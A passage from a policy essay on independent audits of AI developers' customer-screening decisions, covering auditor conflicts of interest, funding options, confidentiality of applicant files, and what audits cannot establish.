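An auditor who depends on the developer may be reluctant to report that it favoured a valuable customer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between AI companies and the outside evaluators who assess them. Evaluators need the companies' cooperation to see new models, so they could lose future access and fees if they write a critical report.

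Illinois addresses part of this problem by barring developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring developers from making payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the job again the following year. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, including limits on how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. In other industries, a client that provides 10% to 15% of a firm's fees typically raises concerns, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

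They also list other ways to pay, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. One of the few experiments they cite tested pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and three other economists found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit even though the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself, but it suggests that developers shouldn't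 choose who audits their customer screening.

Money from other sources can raise doubts too. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Brundage, has raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who want more accountability. They may well be, but they may also own shares in companies whose audits its work could affect.

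Evaluators' political ties can also weaken trust in a report. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long warned about dangers from AI. Such ties don't make a finding wrong. But a team whose members had different ties would make a report easier to trust, because a reader who suspected one member of bias would have more reason to believe a conclusion that all of them had signed.

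Auditing customer screening creates a conflict of interest that model testing often doesn't. The people best qualified to judge applications to a cyber programme work for security firms, many of which want access themselves. A firm that had applied for Anthropic's Red Team Access would be judging its competitors' applications while Anthropic judged its own. Firms with a current or recent application should therefore not audit that programme. Anthropic already accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but a ban on shareholding wouldn't exclude firms that want to become customers.

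### Protecting applicants' information

A careless auditor could do harm by leaking applicants' files. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards from other industries that would also suit customer files. Auditors can read documents in a secure room at the company, use accounts that expire automatically, and see only what their task requires. The system can record every file they open.

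Illinois lets developers impose similar restrictions, including limits on taking notes. These restrictions are reasonable for a customer's list of software flaws, but an auditor who couldn't write down risk scores and revenue bands couldn't compare hundreds of decisions. The developer could let the auditor take away a table of the scores and bands, with a random code in place of each customer's name.

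Decisions that involve the government are harder to audit. If officials object to a partner because of classified intelligence, an auditor without a security clearance can confirm who objected and when the developer acted, but not whether the objection was justified. An audit team member with a clearance might be able to examine the reason and tell the others only whether it concerned misuse.

### What the files cannot settle

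The auditor's methods work best when revenue overrode risk in many similar cases. They work much less well for a few huge partnerships, which may have no similar cases to compare them with. If a developer has four partners that each bring in more than $1 billion a year, four decisions are too few to show a statistical pattern, so the auditor has to read everything about those decisions and interview the people who made them.

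An executive may also have mixed motives. A panel could confirm that a cloud company's public benefit was large enough to justify the risk, but it couldn't tell whether the executive would have approved the company without the revenue, which even the executive might not know.

Applying a risk limit consistently doesn't make the limit safe. A developer could apply a limit of 9 out of 10 to every applicant, ignore revenue and pass the blind review. To judge whether 9 is too high, the auditor would need evidence about what the model can do and how much harm society should accept, and experts could reasonably disagree about the answer. If the developer had chosen a lenient limit because a strict one would have lost too many sales, the evidence would be in drafts and budget discussions, not customer files.

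Auditors should report these limits in numbers where possible. For example, they might report that they read all 100 files on the largest customers and 300 other files, found no unexplained approvals, and could not rule out overrides in up to 1% of the remaining decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn that the public often believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when auditors promise much less. Conclusions about screening would also go out of date. If a developer replaced its head of customer review or opened a new access tier a month after its annual audit, it would need a new check of that change.
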